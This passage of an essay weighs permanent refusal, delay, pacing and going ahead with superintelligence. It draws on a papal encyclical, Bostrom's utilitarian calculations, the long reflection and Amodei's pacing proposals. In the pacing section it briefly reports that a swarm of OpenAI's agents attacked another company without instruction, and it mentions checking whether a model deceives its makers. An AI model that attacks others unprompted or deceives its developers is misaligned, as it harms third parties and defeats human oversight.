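Pope Leo XIV objects to remaking human nature itself. His first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, appeared in May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) treats AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, but criticises transhumanism and posthumanism. According to a summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life, he faults both for seeing progress as overcoming human limits. He thinks relationships, care and openness to God and other people flourish in fragility and finitude. LaPresse's *AI, Pope* (2026) quotes him on our "urgent duty to remain profoundly human".

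This is close to an objective list theory of wellbeing, with the added claim that some goods on the list depend on human limits. The claim is plausible for certain limits, since parents learn a lot about care from a helpless baby. But the Catholic Church also runs thousands of hospitals, which reduce human fragility, so anyone who accepts the Pope's reasoning still has to explain how to distinguish healing people from remaking them.

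Like the transhumanists, Leo hopes that people will be transformed, but he disagrees with them about how it should happen. He writes of an authentic "more than human", which he finds in divine grace. A reader without his faith can reject the claim about grace and still agree with him about care.

These two kinds of refusal have different targets. A safe drug that stopped ageing, developed without AI, might trouble the Pope but would not concern the Statement's signatories. A prohibition on superintelligence would still let people pursue such a drug.

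A prohibition also has to hold everywhere. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence built in any country would threaten all of them, so a national ban needs an international policy behind it. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people will see the danger in existing systems as those systems approach the threshold. He may be right, but people will also see how much the first to build it could gain.

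### Delay, if everyone who might live counts

Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence want it to be temporary. Some of the people who fear superintelligence most expect the best futures to look alien, and would welcome one after a long enough wait.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the best-known argument for patience, though it begins as an argument for hurry. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has $10^{13}$ stars. With very advanced technology each might power $10^{42}$ computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$. The stars could therefore support

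$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses $10^{38}$ lives, or roughly $10^{29}$ a second. Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

It seems to follow that utilitarians should speed up technology as much as they can. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a disaster on the way could lose everything. Suppose the future could last a billion years. A delay of $D$ years loses a fraction $D/10^{9}$ of it, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. The two are equal when

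$$D = 0.01 \times 10^{9} = 10^{7}.$$

Nick Bostrom argues in "Astronomical Waste" that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He says reducing this risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four".

The argument supports a delay of almost any length, provided it ends. A permanent refusal would lose the whole future that Bostrom wants to protect.

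He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because most people think present lives are. The assumption is easier to accept for ten billion people around a star than for simulated minds unlike any we know. But doubts about whether these lives would be happy give his readers another reason to wait. On his figures, spending a thousand years studying which lives are good would lose a millionth of the future. If the research made that future 1% better, the gain would be ten thousand times the loss.

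### Delay, if only people now alive count

Few people alive today would survive even a hundred-year delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people's interests count. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability $x$, or cure ageing. People would then die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately increases life expectancy if

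$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true whenever the risk is below about 97%.

The fifty-year delay below shows how much depends on who counts. I​t uses Bostrom's assumptions about death rates, with invented figures for the risk.

| | Launch now | Wait fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of extinction at launch | 20% | 10% |
| Expected years left for a person alive today | 1,120 | About 390 |
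| Expected share of a billion-year future | 80% | Almost 90% |

Waiting to launch superintelligence is clearly better if all possible future people count, but launching is clearly better if only existing people do. Even if waiting fifty years removed the risk completely, existing people would be better off with a launch now unless the present risk was above about 69%.

Shorter delays can be good for existing people too. The next table gives some of the optimal waiting times calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before adjusting for quality of life.

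| How much of the risk research removes each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 95% risk now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting gains nothing if research makes no progress, and it can end soon if progress is very fast. Bostrom thinks progress will be fastest just after a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then test that system directly. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly to that point and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years.

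These answers can depend heavily on how happy posthuman life would be. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. In the first version of its model, it is best to launch at once. If people care about each year 3% less than the year before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

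Bostrom does not work through the case in which life gets worse, but his formula covers it. If an altered year is worth $q$ times an ordinary one and people can expect $L$ of them, the highest acceptable risk is

$$1 - \frac{40}{qL}.$$

With $L = 1400$, people should accept a 71% risk even if an altered year is only a tenth as good as an ordinary one. With $L = 60$, they should accept no risk if an altered year is worth two-thirds of an ordinary one or less. The case for accepting the risk therefore depends mostly on the promise of enormously long life, and someone who agrees with Bernard Williams that such lives would become tedious will find that promise less persuasive.

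Bostrom considers a similar view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but replies that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. This is a good reply to people who dread frailty, but it does not answer Williams, whose heroine was in perfect health.

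Average life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would agree to. Bostrom notes that the risk could represent the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. Under the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be worthwhile, because the survivors' 1,400 years would bring the average to 56. Hardly anyone would agree to such a launch. His later models assume people are more cautious about gambling with the years they already have, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

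*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. The people who decide when to launch may therefore be tempted to take more risk than their descendants would want.

### Steps, and who holds power meanwhile

If people delay, they must still decide what to do with the time. MacAskill would use it to reach viatopia, so that society could still choose its own future. He and Ord also helped develop an older idea, the long reflection, in which humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. It would then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what is worth doing before taking any irreversible step.

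A long reflection could be part of a viatopia, but people might also learn which lives are good by trying small changes and comparing the results. Brennan's plan to spread enhancement over many generations is similarly cautious. All these proposals suit someone unsure which objections are right, because they let her wait for better evidence before making a permanent choice.

But someone has to hold power during the reflection. Suppose that two centuries in, a group decides it has thought enough and sends out ships to claim the nearest galaxies. Unless somebody stops it, the group could decide most of the future while everyone else is still deliberating. Anyone able to stop every such group for centuries would be more powerful than any government in history, and could end the reflection in their own favour.

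Bostrom describes similar dangers in a pause on AI. The apparatus that enforces it could push the world towards totalitarianism, or a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. He adds that a delay could be extended again and again without anyone intending it. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades may suit them. By then, a new group of fairly young, healthy people may make the same choice.

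Forbidding very little is one way to reduce the danger. Several governments could watch for ships leaving the solar system without interfering much in anyone's life, but stopping people from altering their own minds at home would require far more intrusive surveillance. A reflection of this kind could therefore protect distant galaxies much more easily than keep human nature unchanged.

### Pacing the frontier

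In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed much shorter steps. He called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being instructed to. He thinks even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria.

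In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the last two. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not say where the thresholds should be. His company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

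Unlike people who favour refusal, Amodei wants to pursue the benefits of AI carefully. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. The Statement calls for nobody to build superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

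Pacing also does much less than a long reflection would. Ninety days might be enough to find out whether a model deceives its makers, but nobody could learn in that time whether a life of three hundred years is good. Even if every model did what its makers intended, the makers could still intend the wrong thing. Amodei does say that more time would allow more public deliberation.

Miotti thinks slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a more specific criticism from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They say nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could officially certify unsafe ones. If they are right, a longer wait would help only if people used it to develop better tests.

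In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. If Amodei said yes, he would disagree with the signatories mainly about what is feasible. Mowshowitz expects him to say no, which would mean they disagree about how much risk the benefits are worth.

### Going ahead

People who defend going ahead can admit the danger and point out that the present is dangerous too. This is more persuasive than denying the danger, as President Trump did when he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

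Bostrom writes that "the baseline is not safe". About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and many people and animals suffer. If superintelligence would end nearly all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a 90-day delay would lead to about 15 million deaths.

Nor can a civilisation simply keep what it has. Suppose that wars, engineered diseases and other dangers unrelated to AI carry a 1% chance of destroying it each century. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years is

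$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If the risk were 0.1% a century, the chance would be about 90%. Permanent refusal therefore makes sense only if people can make the world much safer without superintelligence. The same is true of a very long reflection, which is why its advocates want to reduce the risks first.

Delay also harms some people more than others. A healthy woman of twenty-five can wait ten years for a safer launch, but a man of eighty with heart failure probably cannot. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Still, many poor people die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent, and they need money and clinics more urgently than superintelligence.

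The argument shows that the present is bad, but not that superintelligence is the remedy. Bostrom himself expects that medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence would need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Less powerful AI might also supply many of the benefits. Most importantly, people can still correct the evils of the present, but they may be unable to correct those of a future that somebody had locked in.

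### What would change a fair person's mind

No experiment will show whether people who might never exist should count morally, so evidence can't resolve all disagreement about delay. But several findings should shift a fair-minded person's view of delay even if her moral views stay the same.

A treatment for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would be a strong reason to wait longer. Bostrom gives the example of learning that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years, because most people could expect to live to see it. If decades of work with less powerful AI hardly extended healthy life, the case for going ahead would be stronger.

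The case for delay depends partly on the results of safety research. If tests began to predict reliably what new models would do, and the risk kept falling, delay would be worthwhile until the remaining risk was small. If years of research left the risk as high as before, further delay would serve no purpose. People would then have to choose between refusing permanently and accepting the risk, and those who value an ordinary human future would have good reason to refuse.

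Evidence about altered lives should affect the case for refusal most. Suppose people tried a reversible change, went back, and still preferred the altered life. Someone who had refused because she thought such lives would be worse should then drop that objection to this change, though perhaps not to larger ones. If most of them were relieved to be back, supporters of going ahead should expect less from the technology.

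Governments could also learn whether a ban is enforceable by trying a short one. The United States and China might suspend their largest training runs for six months and let each other's inspectors check their data centres. If the inspectors found secret projects, a permanent ban would look much less realistic. If both sides complied, and the authority that enforced the agreement gave up its powers on the agreed date, people would have less reason to fear a longer pause.
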